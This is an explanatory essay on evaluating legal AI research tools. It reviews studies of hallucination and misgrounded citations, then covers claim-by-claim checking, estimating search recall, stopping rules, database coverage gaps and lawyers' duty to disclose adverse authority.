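Fabricated citations, which refer to cases that don't exist, are the best-known error because courts have sanctioned lawyers over them. They are easy to catch by searching for the case in a legal database. A RAG tool that links its citations to documents in its own database should rarely produce them, though Magesh and colleagues mention a 2024 report of Lexis+ AI citing cases from 2025.

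A misgrounded answer has a working link to a real case, often one on the right topic. To find the error, the lawyer has to open the case, understand it, judge its authority and compare it with the statement that cites it. A working link may make the lawyer less likely to do any of this.

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, give the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A tool answers yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A), which does set a 30-day limit for civil appeals. But the next paragraph, 4(a)(1)(B), allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who read the answer on day 35 might give up an appeal they could still bring.

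Advertising for legal tools has often used "hallucination" in the narrow sense. LexisNexis promised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which Magesh and colleagues say is true only in that the links lead to real documents. They point out that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would also be hallucination-free by that standard.

### The Stanford test of 2024

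Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) and, for comparison, GPT-4 without search. They publicly registered 202 queries on 22 March 2024, before the main test, so that they could not choose questions based on how the tools performed. They ran the Westlaw queries from 23 to 27 May and the rest between 22 March and 22 April.

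| Category | Queries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Bar exam questions, or what a court held |
| Jurisdiction or time | 70 | Whether employers in the Sixth Circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case in which absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels was theft |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote a particular opinion |

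Three people with legal expertise scored the answers by hand. A fourth rescored 48 of them using only the written instructions, and agreed with the original score on 85.4%. Since two scorers would sometimes agree by luck, the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa:

> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when scorers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. Here it was 0.77, which implies that the scorers would agree about 37% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.77 is good for a task this complicated, but small differences between tools could still come from inconsistent scoring.

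| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | about 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. But among direct answers alone, the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4. Their advantage came largely from answering fewer questions. Ask Practical Law AI gave many incomplete answers because it searched only guides written by the company's lawyers, not cases and statutes.

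Westlaw's error rate was 33%, against 17% for Lexis+ AI, but its answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219, which gave them more chances to include an error. A rough calculation suggests that length explains only part of the gap. If errors were spread evenly through the text, Lexis+ AI's rate would rise to about 26% for answers as long as Westlaw's.

The tools were most accurate on the false-premise questions. For example, when asked for a case showing that negligent government action can violate due process, Lexis+ AI answered that such action can't and cited cases. The scoring was also more generous on these questions, the only ones where a refusal counted as correct if the tool mentioned that it had found no relevant sources.

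### Where the errors came from

Each tool listed the documents it had retrieved, so the researchers could look for the cause of an error by comparing those documents with the answer. They couldn't see which passages the language model had received, so the causes they assigned are informed judgments. They could assign more than one cause to an answer.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
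|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

These percentages are shares of each tool's hallucinated answers. Multiplying them by the tool's hallucination rate gives shares of all queries. Poor retrieval contributed to errors on about 8% of all Lexis queries and 7% of all Westlaw queries, so the two tools' searches were much closer in quality than the original shares suggest. Reasoning errors contributed on about 5% of Lexis queries and 20% of Westlaw queries. Most of the difference in hallucination rates therefore seems to have arisen after the search, when the model misread material that often looked relevant.

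Some of Westlaw's reasoning errors misstated what a court had decided. One answer cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the money, but the Court had held the opposite. Another said that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, but the opinion was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the game's maker.

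Other errors were closer to invention. The tool described a nonexistent paragraph of a bankruptcy rule and said that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which no state court can do. A lawyer might notice the Nebraska error immediately, but would have to open *Robers* to find the error about that case.

### What the vendors objected to

The first version of the study, published in May 2024, tested Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters replied that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for researching primary law (cases and legislation). LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the researchers had quoted a company executive's claim that RAG reduces hallucinations "to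 nearly zero" without acknowledging that he was describing AI-Assisted Research.

Both objections to the first version were fair, but Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers' three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research. It granted access after they published, and they added the product to the study. The company was right that AI-Assisted Research suited the questions better. It answered about twice as many accurately as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often.

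Thomson Reuters then disputed the new result. In Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, said the tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests "based on how our customers use it", and encouraged customers to compare products themselves. Lerner reported in Law360 Pulse that LexisNexis had also found a lower hallucination rate in its own research, and that the company said it hadn't been in contact with the researchers before the study.

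Magesh and colleagues accept that their queries don't represent everything lawyers ask, and only the vendors know what their customers ask. They chose difficult queries because research matters most for those, and because they wanted to test the claim that RAG had solved the problem.

Westlaw may have been right 90% of the time on everyday questions and 42% of the time on the Stanford team's questions. The two figures may also be based on different definitions of accuracy, because the Stanford team didn't count a correct answer as accurate if it lacked citations. The Stanford figure deserves more weight, since the researchers released their scoring rules and half of their queries (they held back the rest for future tests). Even at 90% accuracy, one answer in ten would be wrong, and the lawyer wouldn't know which answers were wrong.

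In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) argued for the word "errors" instead of "hallucinations", because people often take a hallucination to mean a fabrication. He also wanted more discussion of how much harm errors do and how answers that contain them can still help. This has some merit, because the Stanford scoring treated a long, useful answer with one false detail the same as an answer that was wrong throughout. The Stanford researchers acknowledge that even a citation to an overruled case can help someone start their research.

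The results are now old, and LexisNexis had already released a second version of its tool before the study appeared in a journal.

### Newer tests on legislation

In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight systems they had built. Each combined one of two search methods, BM25 or a semantic retriever called E5, with one of four language models. The systems answered 149 English questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 French questions about Luxembourg's civil code.

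Software split each answer into claims and compared them with a reference answer and the retrieved passages. A claim counted as a hallucination if neither supported it. A stricter measure counted only claims the software judged to be contradicted. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one such claim.

| System | GDPR | GDPR, strict | Civil code | Civil code, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
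| BM25 + GPT-5 | 20.1 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 36.2 | 5.3 | 22.0 | 20.8 |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 30.9 | 14.7 | 15.5 | 20.8 |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 20.1 | 11.4 | 9.5 | 14.8 |
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 20.8 | 45.8 | 24.4 |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 24.1 | 32.1 | 27.9 |

With GPT-5, keyword search (BM25) led to fewer answers with unsupported claims than E5 did on both laws. One likely reason is that BM25 found passages supporting 86% of the points in the model answers on the GDPR, against 65% for E5. With E5, GPT-5 also made more correct claims that had no support in the retrieved passages (8.6% of its claims, against 1.6%). It was probably filling gaps from its training, which can also produce errors. Retrieval can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 did better with E5.

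The strict measure reverses the order on the GDPR, where E5 with GPT-5 has the lowest rate. A contradicted claim is worse than one that merely lacks support, but the software is unreliable at detecting contradictions. The same team checked it against a legal expert in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026). The expert found seven contradicted claims among 453 about the GDPR, and the software caught one of them. Its precision was 2.6%, so it must have raised about 37 false alarms. On the civil code, it caught eight of 24 contradicted claims, with a precision of 24%.

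Some of the strict rates are also higher than the ordinary ones, such as 16.6% against 8.3% for BM25 with GPT-5 on the civil code. A contradicted claim should also count as unsupported, so the two measures must differ in the texts they use or in how they compare claims with them. The ordinary measure is the better guide, although the software made many mistakes on that too.

Most of the faulty answers had only one or two unsupported claims. BM25 with GPT-5 made about 18 claims per answer on the GDPR, of which 1.5% were unsupported. If each claim had a separate 1.5% chance of being unsupported, the share of answers with at least one would be:

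> 1 − 0.985¹⁸ ≈ 24%

The actual figure was 20.1%, slightly lower because some answers contained several errors. A tool can therefore get almost every claim right and still produce an error in one answer out of five.

Das and colleagues then tried six of the systems on 142 new questions written by a legal expert, half on each law. The GPT models again beat Llama, but with GPT-5, E5 did better than BM25 this time. Unsupported claims appeared in 18.3% of answers on the GDPR and 25.4% on the civil code with E5, compared with 22.5% and 33.8% with BM25. The original questions may have favoured BM25, because GPT-4 had generated them from the text of the legislation and probably reused some of its wording. The differences are also small, at three answers out of 71 on the GDPR.

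False premises caused more errors on the new questions. BM25 with GPT-5 had made no unsupported claims on the original 13 false-premise questions, but nearly a third of its answers to the expert's false-premise questions contained them. One question from the original set asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public register. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many of the systems accepted the premise and based their answers on it.

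These tests are easier than researching case law in some ways. Each system searched a single piece of legislation, so it could not cite the wrong court or an overruled decision. Models newer than GPT-5 may make fewer mistakes.

### Newer tests on case law

*CanLegalRAGBench* also tested written answers to its questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash and two smaller open models, Gemma and Qwen, each answered first from the documents that a search had retrieved, then from those that the human experts had chosen. A language model acting as judge split the answers into claims and checked whether the documents supported each one.

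| Model | Unsupported claims, retrieved documents | Unsupported claims, experts' documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 23% | 22% |
| Gemma | 26% | 20% |
| Qwen | 29% | 25% |

Giving the models the right documents reduced unsupported claims by only two to five percentage points. This fits the Stanford finding that many errors arise after the search. The answers did become more useful, as the share of claims that matched the experts' own answers rose by about 15 points for each model.

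The judge was often too strict. Of 25 rejected claims that the researchers examined from Gemini's answers, about 60% were acceptable. Many of these were opening remarks or conclusions that drew several cases together, so no single document stated them. The other 40% were real errors. Applying that share to the lowest rate of unsupported claims, about 20%, gives the researchers' rough minimum error rate of 8%. Their maximum of 29% assumes that the judge was always right. In a sample from Gemma's answers, which were written from the experts' documents, about 58% of the rejected claims were real errors.

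The real errors were mostly small changes with large legal effects:

- **Authority.** One answer presented the minority opinion in *Canada v. Vavilov* as the majority's binding ruling. Another attributed a decision of British Columbia's Supreme Court to the courts of Yukon, where the user lived.
- **Doctrine.** One answer used the test for litigation privilege, which protects documents prepared for a lawsuit, to decide a question about solicitor-client privilege. Both appeared in the same retrieved document.
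- **Conditions.** "Shall not" became "may not" in one answer, and "must do so if requested" became "must do so" in another.
- **Facts.** A user had mentioned taking sick leave for burnout, and the answer assumed a mental disability.
- **Citations.** One answer cited a document that never mentioned social media for a point about tweets, although another retrieved document discussed them at length.

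With only 25 claims in each sample, the errors show what to look for but not how common each type is.

Retrieving more documents may not improve answers. In *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, Kim and Lee (2025) compared 12 RAG set-ups on 1,039 questions that Korean citizens had sent to the finance ministry. Set-ups with higher recall in the first 200 results tended to give worse answers, while those with better reranking gave better ones. The language models received only the top 20 documents, so a relevant statute ranked 150th couldn't inform the answer unless the reranker moved it into the top 20.

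None of these newer tests covers a commercial product, so they don't measure how often the current versions of CoCounsel or Lexis's Protégé make mistakes. Outside tests are slow to run, partly because LexisNexis's terms at the time of the Stanford study prohibited automated queries, so the researchers had to paste in each question by hand.

A firm can run a small test on questions it has already researched, but the result will be imprecise. If lawyers find errors in 5 of 50 answers, the true error rate for questions of that kind could plausibly be from about 4% to 21%. Such a test can rule out a claim of near-perfect accuracy, but it is too imprecise for choosing between two similar products.

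### Checking an answer claim by claim

Suppose a tool gives the Sacramento tenant's lawyer an answer with five statements. The answer and the times are hypothetical, and the times assume a lawyer who knows the field.

| Statement | Citation | Result of the check | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| California landlords must keep rented homes fit to live in. | *Green* | Supported. The court adopted the warranty, and its decision binds the trial court. | 10 |
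| A tenant may move out and stop paying if the landlord breaks this duty. | *Green* | Partly supported. The tenant in *Green* had not moved out, so the lawyer needs authority on tenants who leave. | 20 |
| A text message is sufficient notice. | *Green* | Unsupported. The court decided *Green* in 1974, before text messages existed. | 5 |
| Courts throughout the country apply the same rule. | *Javins* | Overstated. The D.C. Circuit was ruling on dwellings covered by one city's housing regulations. | 10 |
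| This tenant owes no rent after January. | None | Depends on the second and third statements, so it needs new research. | 30 |

Checking this answer of about 60 words takes 75 minutes. All four citations are real and on topic, so software that tested only the links would approve them all. The statement that matters most to the client has no citation, and researching it should also uncover the (invented) appellate decision against tenants who never gave written notice.

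Longer answers take longer to check. At five minutes per claim, an 18-claim answer like those from BM25 with GPT-5 on the GDPR would take an hour and a half. Checking can take longer than research. The Canadian experts spent more than an hour per question judging retrieved documents, but they had researched a batch of eight questions in only two to three hours, or about 15 to 23 minutes each. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the questions in a batch had overlapping facts and the checkers were judging results from several systems. It still suggests that a firm should measure the time spent on checking before counting the time saved on research.

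A lawyer who can't check everything should start with the statements that could change the advice. For lawyers' tools, Taranukhin and Shwartz suggest asking whether a statement would need authority in a memo or brief. All five statements here would, but many longer answers also contain background that wouldn't. The statement about text messages is a good place to start, because checking it takes five minutes and the client's case may depend on it.

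Software can help by splitting the answer into claims, which the program in Das and colleagues' benchmark did almost perfectly. Letting software decide which claims need no further checking is less safe, because when that program labelled a claim about the GDPR as supported, the expert disagreed about 15% of the time. The labels could help a lawyer choose what to read first, but a person still needs to confirm any claim the client will act on.

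Many partly supported statements need only narrower wording. For example, the answer could state that *Green* recognises the warranty in a case about a tenant who had stopped paying rent, and that the tool found no authority on tenants who had already left. Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend this over refusing to answer, which avoids false statements but withholds the law that the sources support.

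## Estimating which cases the search has missed

Checking an answer claim by claim tests only the cases that the tool cited. An answer with ten sound citations reads the same whether the database holds eleven relevant cases or a hundred, because the language model writes from the passages it receives. The number of citations may only reflect how many passages the system is set to pass to the model. If it passes ten, it can produce a ten-citation answer on almost any well-litigated question.

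A list of search results has the same limitation, and researchers can easily mistake high precision for good recall. The best-known measurement of how large this error can be is more than forty years old.

### What one legal team believed it had found

In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) studied lawyers defending a large corporate lawsuit. The team had just under 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) in STAIRS, an IBM system for Boolean full-text search. The lawyers said they needed to retrieve at least 75% of the documents relevant to each request, and that every document in that 75% was essential to the defence.

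The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew both the case and the system turned the requests into queries, and the lawyer who wrote each request graded its results as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant. The lawyer could ask for further searches as often as necessary. A search ended only when the lawyer confirmed in writing that the results were satisfactory, meaning the lawyer believed they included more than 75% of the relevant documents.

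Blair and Maron then had to estimate how many relevant documents the searches had missed. For most requests, less than 2% of the collection was relevant, so a random sample of manageable size would have contained very few relevant documents. They instead drew random samples from parts of the unretrieved material that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. The lawyers graded these samples without knowing that their own searches hadn't retrieved them.

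On the 40 requests used for the final figures, average precision was 79% and average recall was 20%. Recall ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. The lawyers believed they had reached 75% recall on every request, but they did so on only one. The recall figures are upper limits, because the study did not count relevant documents outside the sampled parts. Blair and Maron thought they might have found less than half of the relevant documents that the searches had missed. If they had found exactly half, a measured recall of 20% would correspond to a true recall of about 11%.

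When the lawyers ran the searches themselves on five requests, their average recall was 15.2%, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals. With so few requests, the difference could easily be due to chance.

High precision may have misled the lawyers about how much they had missed, since about four in every five documents they saw were relevant. Blair and Maron looked for evidence of this and found that precision averaged 85.4% on requests where the lawyer accepted the first set of results, against 79% overall, but the difference was not statistically significant. A simpler explanation is that the lawyers could not remember all 350,000 pages, so they had nothing to compare the results with.

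### Why they could not guess the words

One request concerned an accident, so the paralegals searched for "accident" along with some relevant names. Many of the missing documents called it an "event", "incident", "situation", "problem" or "difficulty". Critics tended to write "accident", while people who might be to blame preferred phrases like "unfortunate situation". The minutes of one meeting opened with the remark that everyone knew why they were there. Other relevant documents described conditions before the accident and so could not mention it.

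Another request began with three key terms, and Blair and Maron later found 26 more words and phrases that retrieved further relevant documents. In a third case, they traced a device that had several names. The lawyers knew it as "trap correction", but it appeared in other documents as the "wire warp" or the "shunt correction system". Its inventor called it the "Roman circle method", and people who had tested it in another city called it the "air truck". Blair and Maron spent more than 40 hours on this search and stopped only because they ran out of time.

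Adding required terms made recall worse. The searchers often had to do this, because many single words retrieved more than 10,000 documents. To find a relevant document with a two-word AND query, the searcher has to think of both words and the document has to contain both. Blair and Maron illustrate this with made-up probabilities:

> 0.6 (searcher uses word 1) × 0.7 (document contains it) × 0.5 (searcher uses word 2) × 0.6 (document contains it) = 0.126

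The query has about a 13% chance of finding the document. With five required words and a probability of 0.7 at every step, the chance falls to 0.7¹⁰, or less than 3%. The calculation treats the words as independent, but related words tend to appear together, so the true chances would usually be higher. Even so, each added AND can only remove documents from the results.

Better queries could have found the documents, but the right search terms were hard to identify. Blair and Maron say that leaving this to the user is like selling someone a combination lock and telling them that finding the combination is their problem. They found many of the terms themselves, but they had over 40 years of combined experience, and some requests took them more than 40 hours.

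The 20% figure does not carry over to precedent research. The STAIRS collection held letters and minutes full of slang and misspellings, whereas judges use a fairly standard vocabulary. Semantic search should also connect "incident" with "accident", though it would probably not connect "air truck" with "trap correction". But case law databases are far larger than 40,000 documents, and Blair and Maron argue that recall gets harder to maintain as a collection grows. The lawyers' inability to tell reliably how much they had missed does carry over. They were experienced, knew the case well and could search as often as they liked.

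### The same search in six databases

A lawyer can get some idea of what a search has missed by running it in another database. Mart (2017), in *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact*, entered the same 50 searches into Westlaw, Lexis Advance, Fastcase, Google Scholar, Ravel and Casetext. Each search was limited to the reported cases of one court or group of courts, so it covered almost the same documents in all six databases. Research assistants reviewed the first ten results of each search in each database, 3,000 in all.

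On average, 40% of the cases appeared in only one database's top ten. Another 25% appeared in two, 15% in three and 9.5% in four. About 7% appeared in five or six, according to Mart's summary in the ABA Journal, although the introduction to the original article gives that figure as the share that appeared in all six. Even Lexis and Westlaw, the two oldest services, overlapped by only 28%.

Many of the differences between the databases' results came from irrelevant cases. The assistants judged 67% of Westlaw's results relevant, 57% of Lexis's, and roughly 40% to 45% of those from the other four. But some of the cases that only one database returned were useful. In an earlier trial, Mart searched four databases for "right to receive information", a concept in constitutional law. Of the 40 results, 28 appeared in only one database, and 16 of those were relevant.

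These figures cover only the first ten results. One of the 50 searches returned anywhere from 25 to 1,730 cases, depending on the database, so a case missing from one top ten might have been 11th on that list. The figures are therefore better evidence of what lawyers see when they read only the first page than of what each database can find. Relevance was also a matter of opinion, and the assistants agreed only moderately. All six services may have changed in the years since, and Lexis bought Ravel in 2017.

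Results from one database can also change over time. When Mart repeated the "right to receive information" search in 2016, three years after the first trial, seven of the ten Lexis results were new, although all seven cases had been in the database the first time. A lawyer who may later have to explain a search should therefore save the list of results as well as the query.

Mart concludes that legal research still needs redundancy, meaning several searches in several sources. This is good advice, but a lawyer can't use it to estimate how much a particular set of searches has missed or to decide when to stop.

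### Testing the search on cases already known

The easiest check uses cases the lawyer already knows are important. Before searching, she lists them from a treatise, an old brief or the other side's filings. She then runs the search without their names and looks for them in the results. For the Sacramento tenant, a search of California law has failed if it does not return *Green*, whatever else it returns.

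Checking whether a search finds cases already known to be relevant works well for precedent research, because most areas of law have recognised leading cases. When the search misses one, the lawyer can usually find out why. She may have filtered for the wrong court, set a date limit that excludes the case, or used terms from only one of two relevant doctrines. After fixing the problem, she needs to test the search on different known cases, because she has adjusted it to find the first ones.

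Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. A search with 55% recall has about a 5% chance (0.55⁵) of finding all five known cases, so finding all five does not quite rule out a search that misses nearly half of the relevant cases. The known cases are also likely to be famous, which makes them easier to find than an obscure appellate decision about written notice.

A firm choosing a tool can run the same test on closed matters, using the authorities that both sides and the court cited. Like any gold set made from citations, this list omits relevant cases that nobody cited, but a tool that misses several of the cases central to the outcome is probably a poor choice.

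### Sampling what the search rejected

To estimate recall, someone has to check documents that the search didn't retrieve. This method comes from document review, in which a litigation team sorts through the parties' files for evidence. The collection is fixed, so the team can take a random sample of everything outside the search results.

Suppose a review has found 60 relevant cases and rejected 10,000. A lawyer reads a random sample of 500 of the rejected cases and finds two relevant ones.

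> Estimated number missed = 10,000 × 2/500 = 40
>
> Estimated recall = 60 / (60 + 40) = 60%

The estimate depends on two cases, so luck has a large effect. The 95% interval for the number missed runs from about 5 to about 144, which puts recall between roughly 29% and 92%. Reading four times as many rejects and finding eight relevant ones would give the same recall estimate of 60%, but the interval for recall would still run from about 43% to 78%.

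A search may have missed many relevant cases even if a random sample of the cases it rejected contains none. By the rule of three, a standard approximation, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate of relevant cases is about 3 divided by the sample size. If a sample of 500 contains none, the rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 60 missed cases among 10,000 rejected. If the search found 60 relevant cases, its recall could therefore be as low as 50%.

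The work is also slow, since 500 cases at two minutes each take nearly 17 hours. That may be reasonable in a large lawsuit where the parties dispute whether a document search was adequate, but few questions of law justify it.

The larger difficulty for precedent research is the number of cases the search rejects. If 40 missing cases were scattered among a million judgments, a sample of 500 would have only about a 2% chance of containing any of them. The lawyer first has to define a smaller pool, such as every published California appellate decision that mentions a residential lease. She can then estimate recall within that pool, but the estimate will not account for relevant cases outside it. Blair and Maron accepted the same limitation when they sampled only the parts of their collection richest in relevant documents.

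Even with a manageable pool, sampling is a poor way to find one crucial decision. A sample of 500 from 10,000 has a 5% chance of including any particular case. A lawyer with 17 hours to look for adverse authority would do better to run new searches.

### Estimating the total from two searches

Estimating the number of missed cases from the overlap between two searches takes less work. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in the next.

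Suppose search A finds 30 relevant cases, search B finds 24, and 18 appear in both. Search A found 18 of the 24 cases that B found, or 75%. If A also found 75% of all the relevant cases, there are 30 / 0.75 = 40 in total.

> Estimated total = (30 × 24) / 18 = 40
>
> Different cases found = 30 + 24 − 18 = 36

Together the searches seem to have found 36 of 40 relevant cases, a recall of 90%. For case law, this method is far more practical than sampling because the lawyer has to judge the relevance only of cases she has already retrieved.

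The arithmetic assumes that a case found by one search is no more likely than any other relevant case to be found by the other. Real searches rarely meet that condition. If both queries are about the warranty of habitability, both will find the well-known warranty cases and miss a constructive-eviction case from 1931. If there are 20 such cases that neither search could find, the true total is 60 and recall is 60%, but the counts are still 30, 24 and 18, so the formula still gives 40.

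Two versions of one query in the same tool are therefore a poor pair, and two searches planned by the same AI agent may be little better. A keyword search and a semantic search are a better pair. A text search by one person and a citation search by another who has not seen the first list are better still.

The formula can also give a total that is too high. This happens if one search covers only constructive eviction and the other only the warranty, because they will share few cases. A small overlap is still a good reason to keep searching, but a large overlap is weak evidence that the work is finished if the searches were similar.

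### Following citations, changing the words and changing sides

Precedent research has one advantage over document review because judgments cite each other. A lawyer can follow citations backwards and forwards from one good case, as in the manual routine, and repeat this for every relevant case that turns up. The first round might add twelve cases, the second five, the third only one, and the fourth none.

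Citation chaining doesn't depend on vocabulary, so it can lead from a case about a boiler to one about a furnace. However, it can't reach a case that has no citation link to the ones already found. Two lines of authority may have developed separately, and an isolated decision may never have been cited. Starting a chain from at least one case in each doctrine reduces the risk of missing a separate line, but only a text search is likely to help find an isolated decision.

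Text searches need rewording because, as Blair and Maron found, the choice of words depends on who is writing. A court that sympathises with a tenant may write that the conditions drove her out, while one that does not may write that she "abandoned the premises". The lawyer can list how a tenant, a landlord, a judge in 1930 and a judge today would each describe the problem, and run a separate search for each. New relevant cases found by these searches will supply further terms. It is also worth removing one required word at a time from a Boolean query to see which additional cases the query then returns.

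Searching for the opposing side is a special case of rewording, and probably the most valuable. The Sacramento lawyer would search as the landlord's lawyer would, with a query such as "tenant liable for rent after moving out without written notice to landlord". This should make the invented appellate decision on written notice much easier to find than a query about mould would. Adding "not" to her own query is a poor substitute, since many embedding models handle negation badly. She could also ask an AI tool for the landlord's best argument with authorities, and check those authorities like any others.

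A comparison with a manual search tests the tool and the lawyer's use of it together. A colleague who has not seen the tool's results researches the same question through treatises, key numbers and a citator. The two lawyers then examine every relevant case that appears on only one list and work out why the other search missed it. A missed case that repeats a settled rule matters little, but a missed doctrine suggests a fault that will recur. The colleague's search can also serve as the second search in an overlap estimate. The comparison doubles the work, so it makes most sense for questions that could decide a case and for a firm's first few matters with a new tool.

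### Deciding when to stop

Legal researchers traditionally stop when the same authorities keep appearing. This rule works best when the searches are varied. Finding the same authorities through a treatise, a citator and a search for the other side's arguments is much stronger evidence that the research is thorough than finding them through three similar queries.

Many people stop reading a ranked list after a run of irrelevant results. If 5% of the remaining results are relevant and they are scattered randomly, the chance of seeing 20 irrelevant ones in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. It takes a run of about 60 to bring that chance below 5%. A shorter run may be enough when the ranking is good, because relevant cases should become rarer further down the list, but a relevant case that was ranked wrongly could be anywhere.

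A workable rule for precedent research is to stop when a full round of citation chaining, a reworded search and a search for cases supporting the opposing side have all failed to find a case that would change the advice. This is stricter than stopping when results start to repeat, because the three searches miss cases for different reasons. It is more lenient than continuing until no new cases appear, which could mean spending days reading restatements of *Green*.

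Budgets and deadlines often end the research sooner. The lawyer should then record which searches she left out, so that nobody later assumes she stopped because there were no more authorities to find.

### Cases that are not in the collection

All of these estimates cover only missed cases that are in the collection, because a case outside it can't appear in a sample of rejected cases or in either of two searches of the same database.

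The National Archives' *Courts and coverage* sets out the limits of Find Case Law, its free service for England and Wales. The Court of Appeal's civil judgments start in 2001 and most of the High Court's in 2003. Courts choose which judgments to send. The service does not routinely receive any from county courts, Crown Courts or magistrates' courts, and it has none from Scotland or Northern Ireland. It may also lack spoken judgments that nobody transcribed. The missing county court judgments are a serious gap for a tenant's claim in England, because county courts hear most housing disputes. Their decisions don't bind other courts, but they can show how judges apply the rules and what compensation they award.

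The list of courts covered in Premasiri and Ranasinghe's paper on British judgments omits the House of Lords, which was the highest court until the Supreme Court opened in October 2009. The paper instead gives the absence of earlier Supreme Court judgments as an example of the collection's limits, but there are none from before that date. The missing House of Lords decisions include *Donoghue v. Stevenson*, the 1932 case about a decomposing snail in ginger beer. UK Parliament has the Lords' judgments from November 1996 to July 2009 on its website, and researchers can arrange access to earlier ones through the Parliamentary Archives.

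The National Archives warns that the service may include a judgment but not the later appeal judgment, so a search of this collection alone could find a ruling but miss the decision that reversed it.

Tests of search tools usually can't reveal that relevant cases are missing from the collection. Premasiri and Ranasinghe, for example, removed every citation to a case outside their collection, since no model could have found it. That was the only fair way to compare models, but a user's recall will be lower than the measured recall whenever the law depends on older cases that the collection lacks.

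American collections also vary. According to Mart's 2017 article, federal district court cases went back to 1779 on Westlaw but only to 1923 on Google Scholar, which had no unreported cases. State trial courts publish few opinions, and many disputes settle before a judge writes anything. A lawyer who finds no case on whether a text message counts as notice can't conclude that no judge has ruled on the question.

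Licences limit what a tool may copy, search or train on. BAILII, another free collection of British and Irish judgments, did not allow the automated downloading that Premasiri and Ranasinghe needed, so they obtained a licence from the National Archives instead. In the United States, the main dispute has been over editors' additions to judgments. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the Third Circuit held on 29 September 2026 that copyright protects Westlaw's headnotes and that Ross's use of them to train a competing AI search engine was not fair use. The court refused on 2 December to rehear the case, and Ross plans to ask the Supreme Court to review it (Faisal, 2026, *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*).

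Court opinions are free of copyright, so the ruling does not remove any from rival databases. Ross had about ten million of them. But companies without a licence will have to find other material, such as the synthetic questions that Free Law Project used, to teach a model which passage answers a legal question.

Before relying on a search that found nothing, a lawyer should check which courts and dates the database covers. If the likely source of authority is missing, more queries in the same tool won't help, and she needs another database, the court's own records or a colleague who practises there.

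### When enough cases are enough

Much precedent research does not need every relevant case. *CanLegalRAGBench* points out that some questions have so many relevant cases that even lawyers would not read them all, and that a subset can support a sound answer. It makes an exception for questions about general trends, such as what percentage of a certain kind of case had a particular outcome. A biased selection of cases would give the wrong percentage, even if every case in it was relevant.

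The argument is convincing for settled rules. Once the Sacramento lawyer has *Green* and a few recent appellate decisions applying it, twenty more cases recognising the warranty would add little to her brief. Mart makes the related point that two results that include the most important cases may be worth more than eight that omit them. On this view, a recall of 30% can be adequate, and a lawyer who pursued 95% would be wasting the client's money.

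But the argument assumes that the missing cases resemble the ones she has. That assumption fails for an adverse case, a case that limits the rule to certain tenants, or a case that shows the courts are divided, because any of these could change the answer. In some circumstances she would also have a duty to disclose an adverse case to the court.

If the lawyer has found 36 of 40 relevant cases and her searches were equally likely to miss any of them, a particular adverse case has a 10% chance of being among the four she missed. The chance is probably higher if she wrote all her queries from the tenant's point of view, since the written-notice decision may hardly mention heating or mould. She can reasonably stop looking for cases that support the warranty long before she stops looking for those that limit it.

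## What courts and professional rules require before a lawyer relies on the result

American lawyers must disclose certain adverse cases to the court, but only cases they know about. The duty comes from Rule 3.3 of the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the American Bar Association (ABA) writes as a template for the states. It covers authority from the controlling jurisdiction that is directly adverse to the client and that the other side has not cited. If the Sacramento lawyer finds the (invented) appellate decision against tenants who never gave written notice, and the landlord's lawyer doesn't cite it, she has to cite it herself and argue that her client's texts should count as written notice.

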